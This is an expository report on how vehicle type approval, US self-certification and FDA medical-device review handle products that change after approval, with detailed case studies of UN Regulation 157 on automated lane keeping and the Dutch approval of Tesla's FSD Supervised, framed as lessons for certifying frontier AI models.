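# Certifying products that change after approval: lessons from vehicles and medical devices for frontier AI models

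## How a fixed product is certified, and what learning software changes

Certification is a formal finding, by a public authority or a body it appoints, that a product meets a set of rules. The law on cars and medical devices was developed for products that were finished when they left the factory. An inspector could examine one brake or heart valve, and the result held for all others of the same design. Software has made such results less dependable. A carmaker can now send new driving software to a car years after its sale, and a medical device may contain a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of rules written by an engineer.

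The same question arises for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because their developers keep changing them after release. A certificate would describe the tested version, while the public may be using a later one.

### One car model through type approval

In type approval, an authority certifies that a representative sample of a product design meets set rules, and the certificate then covers every unit built to that design. International type approval is based on a treaty, the 1958 Agreement (third revision, United Nations, 2016). Under this treaty, a UN body called the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) writes UN Regulations, each covering a part or property of a vehicle.

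A carmaker that wants approval for the brakes on a new hatchback applies to a government approval authority, such as the RDW in the Netherlands or the KBA in Germany. It can apply in only one country, and it must submit a detailed description of the brakes, with drawings and diagrams as needed. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency tells applicants that this documented specification becomes part of the approval.

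Before granting approval, the authority must also check that the manufacturer can keep building the same product. As evidence, it may accept a certificate under ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management.

Next, if the hatchback comes in several versions, the authority chooses to test the one likely to perform worst, which for brakes might be the heaviest, and records its reasons. The treaty's term for this is "worst-casing". A technical service, meaning a test laboratory or assessor that works for the authority, runs the tests or supervises them at the maker's site. Technical services must be free of influence from interested parties, although some UN Regulations let the maker act as one.

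If the brakes pass, the authority issues a certificate and a number. The treaty text gives an example, `E4*58R00/00*0004*02`, which stands for the Netherlands (E4), UN Regulation 58 in its original version, the fourth approval and the second extension of that approval. The number includes the version of the rules but not the version of the product's software.

After approval, the maker must keep showing that production units match the sample, a duty called conformity of production. It repeats agreed tests at set intervals and keeps the results for up to ten years. The authority reviews these controls at least once every three years, and its inspector may pick units at random for testing. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *What is Vehicle Type Approval?*, approval is impossible without this arrangement, and the authority checks for it before the first car is sold.

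The certificate is valuable because every country that applies the UN Regulation in question must accept the Dutch or German approval without further testing or paperwork. If one of them finds cars that do not conform, it tells the authority that issued the approval. That authority then has three months, with a possible extension of three more, to get a breach of the technical requirements corrected. Other countries may ban sales in the meantime. If the breach is not corrected by the deadline, the authority must withdraw the approval, at least temporarily. The system therefore depends heavily on the judgement of a single authority, which the maker chose.

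Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) reports that the RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised in April 2026, at first only for the Netherlands. This driver-assistance software takes over many driving tasks while the driver stays responsible. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the RDW spent more than 18 months on the approval. Its staff carried out over 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres that test cars had driven in Europe. They also checked how Tesla had collected its data and reviewed its statistics. The RDW issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and components, so very few can get this much attention.

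### Self-certification and the 1998 Agreement

The United Nations lists 60 parties to the 1958 Agreement. The United States, China, Canada and India are not among them. A country can also join and apply only some of the UN Regulations, as Andorra did when it joined in 2023 and took on eight.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Federal law requires the maker to certify to the dealer at delivery that the car complies with the safety standards, and to fix a permanent label to it (OpenJurist, *49 USC 30115*). A maker breaks the law if it issues a certificate that it would have known was materially false had it taken reasonable care. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars in advance. Since 1968, it has bought new cars from dealerships and paid independent laboratories to test them (NHTSA, *OVSC Mission*). If a car appears to fail, NHTSA investigates,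 which can lead to a recall.

One advantage of self-certification is that there is no official certificate to go out of date when a product changes. But the maker's own certificate covers the car only as delivered. If an update alters the brakes two years later, the label on the door doesn't show whether they still meet the standards, and the agency has to rely on its powers over defects and recalls.

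WP.29 also serves a second treaty, which countries of both kinds could join. The United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998), or 1998 Agreement, harmonises the technical rules and leaves each country to enforce them in its own way. Its annex defines both type approval and self-certification. Members adopt a global technical regulation by consensus, and a country that votes for one must put it through its own lawmaking process. The country may still decide against the regulation if it gives its reasons within 60 days. No member has to recognise another's certificates. The United Nations counts 40 parties, including Japan, the European Union and all four of the large countries absent from the 1958 Agreement.

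### One medical device through the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices under a framework that Congress first set up in 1976. FDA's *Step 3* describes three classes, with controls that get stricter from class I to class III. Most class I devices need no review before sale.

Suppose a company has written software that reads chest X-rays and marks signs of pneumonia. This is an AI-enabled device, a medical device (stand-alone software counts) in which a machine-learning model performs a medical function. The company's regulatory route depends on the risk to patients and on whether a comparable device, which the FDA calls a predicate, is already on the American market. The review goals below come from rapath's *De Novo vs 510(k) vs PMA*, an unofficial guide.

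| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show | Review goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Low to moderate risk, with a predicate | Substantial equivalence to the predicate | 90 days |
| De Novo classification | Low to moderate risk, no predicate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness under the controls for the new device type | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness on the device's own evidence, usually with clinical data | 180 days |

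If our X-ray reader is the first of its kind, it goes through De Novo. Once the FDA has authorised it, a competitor can use it as a predicate and needs only a 510(k). This is in principle a lighter burden than premarket approval, because the competitor compares its product with the predicate instead of demonstrating safety and effectiveness independently. In practice, a 510(k) still takes substantial work. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* reports that the average submission is over 1,000 pages, more than twice as long as in 2009.

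The weak point of a comparative standard is drift. Each new device may differ a little from its predicate and then become a predicate itself, so the tenth device in the line may resemble the first only loosely. The FDA can limit this by stopping a device from being used as a predicate, and it had done so for 1,758 devices since 1976, 84 per cent of them since 2012. The agency believes the system works because fewer than 2 per cent of 510(k) devices a year are subject to a recall in its two more serious categories. That figure is reassuring about defects that somebody noticed, but it is weaker evidence about software that misses one more pneumonia in every fifty than it should, since no single missed case looks like a broken device.

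In Europe, the maker of a medium- or high-risk device applies to a notified body rather than to an agency like the FDA. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national government has designated and supervises. It audits the maker's quality system, examines the technical documentation and issues a certificate. The maker itself then declares that the device meets the legal requirements and puts the CE mark on it.

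### Four assumptions, and what breaks them

Type approval and device review differ in who decides and on what evidence, but both assume that the maker can describe the product in advance, that tests sample its behaviour adequately, that every unit is alike, and that nothing important changes after approval.

A set of drawings comes close to fully describing a brake, because an engineer can work out from them what the brake will do. A machine-learning model's parameters, the numbers set during training, describe it just as exactly, but nobody can tell how it will behave by reading millions of numbers. For example, Tesla's FSD Supervised was trained on billions of kilometres of driving data, according to *Tesla FSD Supervised Officially Approved in the Netherlands* (2026), an article from Tesla North, a news site for Tesla enthusiasts. An approval file can list the sensors, the intended use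 and the driver's duties, but people mostly find out how the car will handle an odd junction in Utrecht by driving it there.

Learned models are also harder to test. Worst-casing works for brakes because engineers know that a heavier vehicle takes longer to stop, so if the heaviest version passes, the lighter ones are very probably fine. A learned model's errors need not follow any such pattern. The X-ray reader may do well on faint, difficult images but fail on easy ones from another hospital, because it learned to rely on a feature of the first hospital's machines that has nothing to do with pneumonia. No one would have known to choose those easy images as the worst case.

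The usual substitute is a large volume of testing, but this establishes less than one might expect. Suppose that the 1.8 million kilometres in the Tesla assessment had passed without a particular kind of failure. If such failures occur at random at a constant rate *r* per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in *n* kilometres is e^(−*rn*). Setting this to 5 per cent gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*. The test distance would therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above one failure in 600,000 kilometres, and ordinary drivers have fatal crashes far less often than that. The RDW also ran its own tests and compared the data with data from recent Teslas without the system, which helps with common events but much less with rare ones. The calculation also assumes that the same software drove every kilometre, so after an update someone has to argue that the kilometres driven by the old version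 are still evidence about the new one.

One response is to limit the situations the product may encounter. WP.29 did this in UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which has been in force since January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record.

The 1958 Agreement assumes that every unit is alike, and under it the maker certifies that each product it sells was made identical to the approved one. But two cars with identical hardware can behave differently if their software differs. The RDW warns that Teslas in Europe run different software versions from those in the United States, and that the two should not be compared one-to-one. American crash statistics for a system of the same name are therefore poor evidence that the European product is either safe or dangerous. Even neighbours with the same car may be running different versions if one has installed the latest update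 and the other has put it off.

Remote updates most directly undermine the assumption that nothing important changes after approval. After the RDW approved FSD Supervised, Tesla began offering it to Dutch owners, whose cars had left the factory under earlier approvals. By the RDW's count, nearly 40,000 cars in the Netherlands soon had it. The approval system handled this change, because the RDW examined the software first, but the case also shows how large a change a finished car can receive remotely.

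Both regimes made some provision for changes after approval. A vehicle maker must tell the authority without delay when the details in its file change, and the authority decides whether to test again. American device makers generally need a new submission when a software modification could significantly alter safety or effectiveness, according to the law firm McDermott+'s note *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. These rules suit a product that changes occasionally, but they become very burdensome when a maker wants to release an improvement every few weeks. Separate rules determine which changes are significant.

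Vehicle regulators have begun to inspect companies as well as test samples. Since July 2022, new types of car in the EU have had to meet UN Regulation 156, on software updates, if their makers send out updates after registration that affect approved characteristics. Assessors audit the maker's management system and interview its staff, an approach that the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes as very different from that of conventional regulations. Session reports on GlobalAutoRegs say that in March 2026 WP.29 backed new standards for technical services, the test laboratories, because UN Regulations increasingly include audits of processes.

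How badly the old assumptions fail depends on where the learning happens. A locked model, such as the locked form of the X-ray reader, keeps its parameters fixed in use until the developer releases a new version. Its accuracy can still fall, for instance if the hospital buys a new scanner whose images look unlike those in the training data. A carmaker that retrains its model on data from its fleet and ships the result every month is also releasing a series of locked models. An authority may find this pace uncomfortable, but each release is a fixed version that a laboratory can test.

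Continuous learning means that the model changes its own parameters while in use, without a separate release. Suppose the X-ray reader adjusts itself whenever a radiologist corrects it, and two hospitals install identical copies on the same day. One hospital treats mostly children and the other mostly elderly smokers. A year later, their devices differ from each other and from the one the FDA reviewed.

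## Limiting what may be approved: the automated lane keeping rules

UN Regulation 157, dated June 2020, allows approval of only one form of automated driving, the automated lane keeping system (ALKS). An ALKS drives the vehicle within a motorway lane without driver input until it signals the driver to take over.

### From hands on to hands off

No authority could approve an automated lane keeping system under the older rule, UN Regulation 79 on steering equipment. Its drafters assumed that a driver would always be in primary control, and they excluded "autonomous steering systems", which follow signals from outside the vehicle. A car's own electronics could steer continuously only up to about 10 km/h, which is enough for parking. Above that speed, they could make brief corrections, such as for a side wind.

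Amendments from 2017 onwards allowed a car to steer itself along its lane at higher speeds, and later to change lanes at the driver's command, but the driver had to keep hold of the wheel. The amended rule also defined a category, B2, for hands-off lane keeping over extended periods, but set no technical requirements for it, so there was nothing to test a car against.

The group that had worked on these steering functions then drafted Regulation 157, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. Under the new rule, the activated system has primary control, and the driver can override it at any time. GlobalAutoRegs records that WP.29 adopted the text by 42 votes to none, with one abstention. The United Nations counts 57 parties that now apply it.

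### The original limits

The first version of the rules, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), covered passenger cars at up to 60 km/h. The road had to be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The car had to stay in its lane, even when swerving to avoid a crash. On most motorways, the system could in effect be used only in traffic jams.

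Each limit leaves the assessor with far fewer situations to consider. On a road with a barrier and no junctions, nobody has to show how the software handles a left turn across traffic or a child on a bicycle. The speed limit also makes mistakes less harmful, since a car at 130 km/h has 4.7 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 60. The drafting group, however, agreed to the passenger-car restriction in order to finish on time, according to a later industry proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

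### Handing back control

The driver may look away from the road but may not leave the seat, undo the belt or fall asleep. The current text of *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) requires the car to detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns the driver, and at most 15 seconds later it signals the driver to take over.

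Suppose the driver is watching a film while the car follows a queue at 60 km/h, and the lane markings disappear. The car issues a transition demand, a request to take over, with a picture of hands on a steering wheel and a sound or vibration. The film stops automatically. If the driver doesn't react, the warning must become more insistent within four seconds.

The car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally no harder than 4 m/s². From 60 km/h, it would travel 167 metres in those ten seconds and another 35 metres while braking at that rate. From 130 km/h, it would travel 361 metres and then another 163 metres. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once. For an event known in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car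 to stop before reaching it.

A data recorder logs whether the driver or the system was driving. It makes an entry whenever the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry includes the reason, a time accurate to one second and the software version then in the car. The entries must be readable after a serious crash. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in 2022 GRVA, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles, agreed that the recorder's main purpose was to monitor safety and to identify when the system was in control. Courts and insurers may find the data useful for deciding liability, but the working party did not design it for them. The list of entries is short and contains no video, so an investigator would learn that the car braked hard at 14:03:07 but would need other evidence to find out why.

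### The cut-in rule

Most of the regulation's performance requirements are general. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, for example, which leaves plenty to argue about. For a car that cuts in, however, there is a formula. It uses the time to collision (TTC), meaning the gap between the two cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. The system must avoid a crash if

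TTC > *v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the difference in speed. The clock starts when the intruder's front tyre is 30 cm past the lane marking. The rule applies if the other car holds a steady, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment.

A car that brakes at 6 m/s² closes a further *v*²/(2 × 6) metres before the two speeds match. Dividing this distance by *v* gives a time, which is the first term of the formula. The remaining 0.35 seconds allows time for the system to react and the brakes to build up force.

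| Speed of the automated car | Speed of the car cutting in | TTC above which a crash must not happen | Gap at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 40 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m |
| 130 km/h | 110 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m |
| 130 km/h | 80 km/h | 1.51 s | 20.9 m |

The threshold depends only on the difference in speed, so it is the same at 60 against 40 km/h as at 130 against 110. This is physically correct if the other car keeps its speed. But if the car cutting in then brakes, a gap of 4.5 metres is far more dangerous at 130 km/h than at 60, and the formula excludes that case.

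Below the threshold, a crash does not break this particular rule, but the system still must not deactivate or unreasonably change its control strategy. A maker therefore cannot have the software hand over to the driver half a second before impact.

Such a rule is useful for certification because it does not depend on how the software works. A technical service can stage the same cut-in for a hand-written program, a neural network or a later retrained version of that network, and check whether the vehicle hits the other car.

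### The competent and careful driver

In situations for which the regulation gives no specific formula, the system must keep the risk at least as low as "a competent and careful human driver" could. Annex 3 of the regulation provides two mathematical models of this driver. Assessors may use them as guidance on whether a crash is preventable when another car cuts in, the car ahead swerves out and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly.

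The driver in the first model reacts late but brakes hard. The driver notices another car drifting only when it is more than 37.5 cm from the middle of its lane, which is as far as cars normally wander. Recognising the danger then takes 0.4 seconds, and moving to the brake takes another 0.75 seconds. Deceleration rises over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s². A cut-in counts as dangerous only when the time to collision is under two seconds.

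In the second model, the driver looks ahead and slows down early. The model calculates a safe gap, at which comfortable braking at 4 m/s² would be enough if the other car made an emergency stop, and a smaller unsafe gap, at which the driver would have to brake at 6 m/s². Between the two, the driver brakes gently, in proportion to how far the gap has shrunk from safe towards unsafe. A second calculation triggers harder braking when a collision is imminent.

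The two driver models can respond quite differently to the same situation. If a car moves in 35 metres ahead at 40 km/h while the car behind is travelling at 60 km/h, the time to collision is 6.3 seconds, so the first driver does nothing. The second starts braking at about 2.2 m/s², because 35 metres is between the unsafe gap of 29 metres and the safe gap of 42 metres. Since the regulation allows either model, an assessor's choice can affect which crashes count as preventable.

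The rules can require an automated system to do better than either model. The quickest cut-in that the formula covers is an example, again with the automated car at 60 km/h and the other car at 40 km/h. The TTC is about 1.53 seconds when the other car begins to move sideways, 0.72 seconds before the clock starts. The first model's driver needs at least 1.15 seconds to begin braking, which leaves less than 0.4 seconds, too little time to slow by 20 km/h. An automated system must avoid this crash, although the model driver would not.

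The benchmark is weakest on errors that people seldom make. In all three events, another vehicle does something abrupt, and the models assume that the driver has seen it correctly. They don't estimate how often a careful person would mistake a shadow for a lorry. A learned system might react faster than any driver in every modelled event and still do badly in a situation that no one anticipated.

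### Audit, track and road

An approval authority gets most of its evidence from an audit of the maker's documents. The maker sets out what the system does, its limits and how it handles each hazard. It has to show that the system will not raise risk compared with manual driving, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. Assessors spot-check the argument for selected hazards and may inspect confidential analysis at the maker's premises. They also simulate a fault in at least one component.

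Two items in the audit concern change. The maker must declare automated functions that are present in the car but switched off, before anyone uses them. If the system contains continuous learning algorithms, the maker must also document how they process data. The regulation sets no further conditions on learning while the car is in use.

In the track tests that come next, the authority selects the speeds, angles and distances, so a maker cannot simply tune its car to a published test. The tests must include hard cases, and some in which braking cannot prevent a collision. The car also fails if it brakes sharply for a harmless object such as a manhole cover. Simulation may supplement these tests but cannot replace them.

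Finally, the authority tests the car in ordinary traffic on routes it chooses. The test must include at least five hours in heavy congestion and, if the system can also be used in flowing traffic, ten hours there, or else 16 hours in total. Sixteen hours at a constant 130 km/h is 2,080 kilometres. By the same calculation as for Tesla's test distance in the Netherlands, a faultless run of that length would rule out only failures more frequent than about one in 700 kilometres. A road test can expose clumsy driving or a misread speed limit, but it cannot show that serious crashes are rare. The finding that the car matches a careful driver therefore rests mainly on the maker's analysis and on the assessors' ability to find flaws in it.

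### Raising the limits

Germany proposed allowing speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes in September 2020, four months before the original rule took effect. GlobalAutoRegs lists eleven delegations as broadly in favour, including China, France and Britain. Switzerland objected that it was already revising its traffic law on the assumption of a 60 km/h limit. Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposals either, and pointed to the work plan WP.29 had already agreed for automated vehicles.

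A special group then worked on the details. Higher speeds raised problems that hardly exist in a traffic jam, such as wrong-way drivers and waves of braking that grow as they travel back through a line of cars. The French expert noted that owners replace their tyres, sometimes with winter tyres, so a car's grip may differ from the approved vehicle's. The American expert wanted to separate emergency lane changes from those made for convenience, which he thought belonged with the broader work on automated driving.

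GlobalAutoRegs dates the extension to heavy vehicles to June 2022 and the higher speed limit to January 2023.

| | Original text, January 2021 | After the amendment of January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Vehicles | Passenger cars | Also vans, lorries and buses (since June 2022) |
| Lane changes | None | Allowed with sufficient sensors to the side and rear |
| Minimum forward sensor range | 46 m | 46 m at 60 km/h, rising to 150 m at 130 km/h |
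| Where the car stops if the driver does not respond | In its lane | In the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder |

The new speeds came with conditions. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, because a car that stops in a fast lane is a hazard. Before an ordinary lane change, a system that detects no vehicle behind must assume that a car is approaching from just beyond the range of its sensors, at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. A supplement that WP.29 adopted in June 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025) confines ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching traffic. It also keeps the heaviest lorries and buses out of lanes that lack a speed limit covering all vehicles.

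The amendment that raised the system's speed limit also weakened one requirement. The original text required the car, at any speed up to the system's maximum, to avoid a pedestrian who walks across its path. The amended text keeps this requirement only up to 60 km/h. Above that, the system need only have strategies to reduce the chance of a collision, presumably because the drafters accepted that a car at 130 km/h cannot always stop for someone who steps out.

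The latest proposal concerns mutual recognition. Unlike a brake, an automated car must obey the traffic law of each country it drives in, and the authority that approves it may know only its own country's. The certificate already lists the countries for which the maker declares that compliance with local rules has been assessed. In July 2026 the trade associations of carmakers and their suppliers, OICA and CLEPA, proposed a fuller procedure, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). The maker would explain how the system identifies traffic rules and how it has been tested in each territory. At least 30 days before granting an approval, the authority would have to inform and consult its counterparts in the other countries where the system can be activated. They would have 30 days to comment on the authority's interpretation of the regulation, with the 1958 Agreement's dispute procedure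 as a last resort. The working party adopted an amended version in September 2026, and WP.29 is due to vote in March 2027.

The receiving countries could give their views but would have no veto. Even so, this is a notable concession, because the system's main attraction is that one approval is valid everywhere.

### Which cars got approval, and what happened to them

In December 2021 Germany's KBA granted the first approval to Mercedes-Benz for Drive Pilot, which worked in heavy traffic at up to 60 km/h in the S-Class saloon and the electric EQS. The industry calls such systems Level 3, on a scale by the engineering body SAE, because the driver may stop watching the road, whereas at Level 2 the driver must supervise throughout.

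The approval puzzled Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher in Bielefeld. In *Mercedes and Autonomous Driving*, Ladkin (2021) wrote that the only 60 km/h limits he knew of on German motorways were in the narrow lanes past roadworks. He overlooked traffic jams, which the system was designed for, but buyers may well have reacted similarly.

BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3 for the 7 Series. The BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) advertised it for speeds up to 60 km/h and for use in the dark. The system went on sale in Germany in March 2024 for €6,000. According to BMWBLOG, it did not work in roadworks, in rain or in wintry weather below 3 °C.

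In December 2024 the KBA extended the Mercedes approval to 95 km/h. *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h* (2024), from the technical service TÜV Rheinland, mentions new track and road tests and a report of almost 150 pages. The approval required the car to be in the right-hand lane, behind another vehicle, at more than 4 °C. Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) explains that existing owners got the faster version free, over the air or at a workshop, with no new parts. The company noted that German law already allowed 130 km/h and said it hoped to reach that speed by the end of the decade.

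Both makers have since retreated from Level 3. Mercedes paused Drive Pilot in January 2026 and left it out of the facelifted S-Class. A company spokesman said Mercedes did not want to offer a system with little benefit to customers and expected a better one in two or three years (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). BMW dropped its version from the 7 Series facelift that spring. They had been the only companies offering Level 3 in Germany, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Fiat, had already scrapped its programme, Carscoops reports. In November 2026 BMW was still citing weak demand but was continuing development, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026).

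### Did the rule hold the technology back?

Dnistran partly blames regulation, along with high cost, for Drive Pilot's limited usefulness. He describes the American version, which could not exceed 40 mph and worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada. In Europe, the legal speed limit does not explain this well. The regulation allowed 130 km/h from January 2023, yet BMW launched a 60 km/h system more than a year later, and Mercedes took almost two years to reach 95 km/h. The regulation also does not contain the exclusions that must have annoyed owners most, such as cold weather or the lack of a car in front. The makers set these themselves because they could not vouch for the system in those conditions.

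The 60 km/h limit might have held carmakers back earlier, when they chose their sensors. They make that choice years before a launch and may have bought hardware suited to traffic jams. This may be true of BMW, but it fits Mercedes less well, because its existing cars could go from 60 to 95 km/h with new software alone.

A more serious criticism is that Regulation 157 chose the wrong capability to regulate. Investment has moved to supervised systems that also work in towns, and to robotaxis. The regulation covers neither, and WP.29 has had to write a separate rule for automated driving in general, UN Regulation 185. Mercedes is replacing Drive Pilot with a Level 2 system that handles city streets while the driver watches. WardsAuto notes that turning this into Level 3 would mainly require duplicate steering, braking and power systems, which are expensive. BMWBLOG puts the price of BMW's hands-off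 Level 2 option in the iX3 at €1,450, about a quarter of the price of Personal Pilot L3. A strict rule for one narrow product thus left makers with a cheaper alternative that does more but relies on the driver's attention as its backup. Whether that is safer overall depends on how well people supervise a car that rarely needs them to intervene.

Regulators had little experience with the first automated lane keeping rule when they considered raising the speed limit to 130 km/h, although gaining such experience is the usual argument for raising limits in steps. Germany proposed the increase before the first rule was in force, and WP.29 voted on it in June 2022, about six months after the KBA approved the first car. The crash record since then is unlikely to provide much evidence either, because three expensive models with few buyers do not cover enough kilometres to reveal a rare fault.

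Proceeding in steps did give the negotiators time to work out requirements for higher speeds, such as sensor range and safe stopping places, before any car needed them. It also gave technical services practice on an easy case. But it caused delay, as 27 months passed between Germany's proposal and the amendment's entry into force. For motorway driving the delay mattered little, because no carmaker was ready to use the higher limit when it took effect.

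## Approving a technology the rules do not yet describe

WP.29 wrote the automated lane keeping rule before any carmaker had such a system on sale. EU law also allows an authority to approve a new product before there is a rule for it. Tesla used this route to bring FSD Supervised to Europe.

### The exemption in Article 39

Article 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the main EU law on approving motor vehicles, lets a maker apply for approval of a new technology that is incompatible with one or more existing rules. The maker must explain the incompatibility, describe the technology's effects on safety and the environment, and present test results proving that its own measures offer at least as much protection as any rule it cannot meet.

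This is a comparative standard, like the one for a 510(k) device, but the comparison is with a rule instead of an older product. Suppose a rule requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. A manufacturer that wants to drop this requirement has to show that an alternative, such as a camera that watches the driver's eyes, protects people at least as well. That is hard to judge because the rule does not include an estimate of how many crashes it prevents.

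The national authority may grant a provisional approval before the Commission decides. The approval is valid only in the authority's own country, and the heading of the certificate must make that clear. The authority must promptly send a file with the maker's case to the Commission and the other member states. Any other member state may then accept the approval for its own territory by informing the authority in writing, and Article 39 does not require it to run its own tests first.

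The Commission must authorise approval for the whole EU, and member states vote on the authorisation in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. At least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, must vote in favour, according to *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The Commission can restrict the approval, for example by capping the number of vehicles, but the approval must be valid for at least 36 months.

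If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months after its decision. Cars built under the approval before then may still go on sale in the countries that accepted it. The drafters seem to have had in mind a part like an unusual headlamp, which stays in the car it came with. Article 39 does not mention software that owners have downloaded to cars built under earlier approvals.

If the Commission agrees, Article 40 requires it to start adapting the rules immediately. If the exemption concerns a UN Regulation, the Commission must propose amending that Regulation. Any restrictions on the approved product end once the amended rule is in place. If the rules have still not changed, the Commission may extend the approval at the request of the country that first granted it.

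### Assistance with a responsible driver

FSD Supervised could not fully meet UN Regulation 171, which has been in force since September 2024. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), to which WP.29 belongs, published the text as *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The regulation covers driver control assistance systems, which are Level 2 systems that provide sustained help with steering and speed while the driver stays responsible.

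The regulation is more lenient towards the software than Regulation 157 is, because a person is always supposed to be ready to step in. Some of its requirements are absolute, but others use the phrase "shall aim to", which allows for occasional failure. For instance, if the system detects a risk of collision, it must aim to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The requirements for monitoring the driver are more exact. Suppose a driver travelling at 130 km/h looks down at a phone and ignores every warning. The car must warn the driver to look up within five seconds, and more insistently three seconds later. Within another five seconds, it must signal the driver to take control. Within 18 seconds of the driver looking down, by which time the car has travelled 650 metres, it must begin bringing itself to a safe stop. If a driver watches the road but lets go of the wheel, the car must signal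 the driver within ten seconds to hold it.

The drafters acknowledged that this monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver is watching the road but thinking about something else. They also expected people to supervise less carefully as the systems improved. This makes it hard to conclude from better software that the car and driver together are safer.

The 2024 text had headings for hands-off driving and for manoeuvres started by the system, but its drafters left the main paragraphs under them "reserved". The text allowed a car to change lanes if the driver ordered it or confirmed the system's proposal. An authority had no complete set of requirements for testing a car that changed lanes by itself.

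WP.29 filled these gaps with the 01 series of amendments. The proposal, UNECE's *UN R171* (2024), covers system-initiated manoeuvres and systems that do not ask the driver to hold the wheel. The United Nations (2025) notified countries that amendments to the regulation would bind them from 26 September 2025, and these appear to be the 01 series. WP.29's members adopted a further set, the 02 series, in June 2026 (UNECE, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026).

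| Version of Regulation 171 | Date | Hands-off driving | Manoeuvres started by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | In force September 2024 | Reserved | Main requirements reserved |
| 01 series | Binding from September 2025 | Possible on motorways | Possible |
| 02 series | Adopted June 2026 | Extended | Extended |

Delegates have since worked on provisions for "highway-like roads". According to an amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs, these have no junctions, level crossings or marked pedestrian crossings, and a car would not have to ask drivers to put their hands on the wheel there either. China's expert objected that the concept did not fit how his country classifies roads.

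### What Tesla asked for

Tesla's application combined the ordinary rule, Regulation 171, with the exemption in Article 39. It covered more than 400 requirements under the two, Electrek reports, and its evidence included over 4,500 track test scenarios and 13,000 rides with customers.

The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), explains where Tesla's FSD Supervised departs from the existing rules. The driver does not have to hold the wheel, whereas the rules allow hands-off driving only on motorways. When the car cannot reliably determine the speed limit, it may adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic. Tesla also needed several smaller exemptions because the rules treat tasks such as keeping in lane and changing lanes as separate functions, while FSD Supervised works as a single end-to-end system.

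Drivers could also let the car exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50 per cent. On a 50 km/h street, it could reach 75 km/h, with 2.25 times the kinetic energy it would have at the limit. This setting is hard to reconcile with the 2024 text of Regulation 171, which prohibits a default offset above the limit. According to Traficom, supporters of the setting argued that the system sometimes misreads limits and might otherwise drive too slowly. Tesla added that a car that kept strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers did not.

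The RDW granted provisional approval on 10 April 2026 and notified the Commission. Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, the RDW's head of type approvals, argued that a system good enough for the Netherlands, with its narrow streets and cyclists, was good enough for other countries too (Alvarez, 2026, *Dutch regulator RDW notifies EU of plan to approve Tesla FSD (Supervised)*).

Traficom, Finland's transport agency, had questions about Finnish roads that a Dutch test might not answer. It wanted to know how the car would overtake on two-way roads where bends and hills block the view, and how it would behave on slippery surfaces at higher speeds. It also pointed out that a driver with free hands must take hold of a wheel that may already be turning before taking over. Traficom was still positive overall, and thought the system often made safer decisions than a person.

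### How other countries responded

Lithuania and Estonia were among the first to accept the Dutch approval, according to *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*, by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels. In September Slovenia became the sixth EU country to clear the system. It recognised the Dutch decision without testing the car itself, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*. By early December twelve countries had recognised it, most recently Italy, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026). Most were smaller states, so they could not make up the necessary share of the population.

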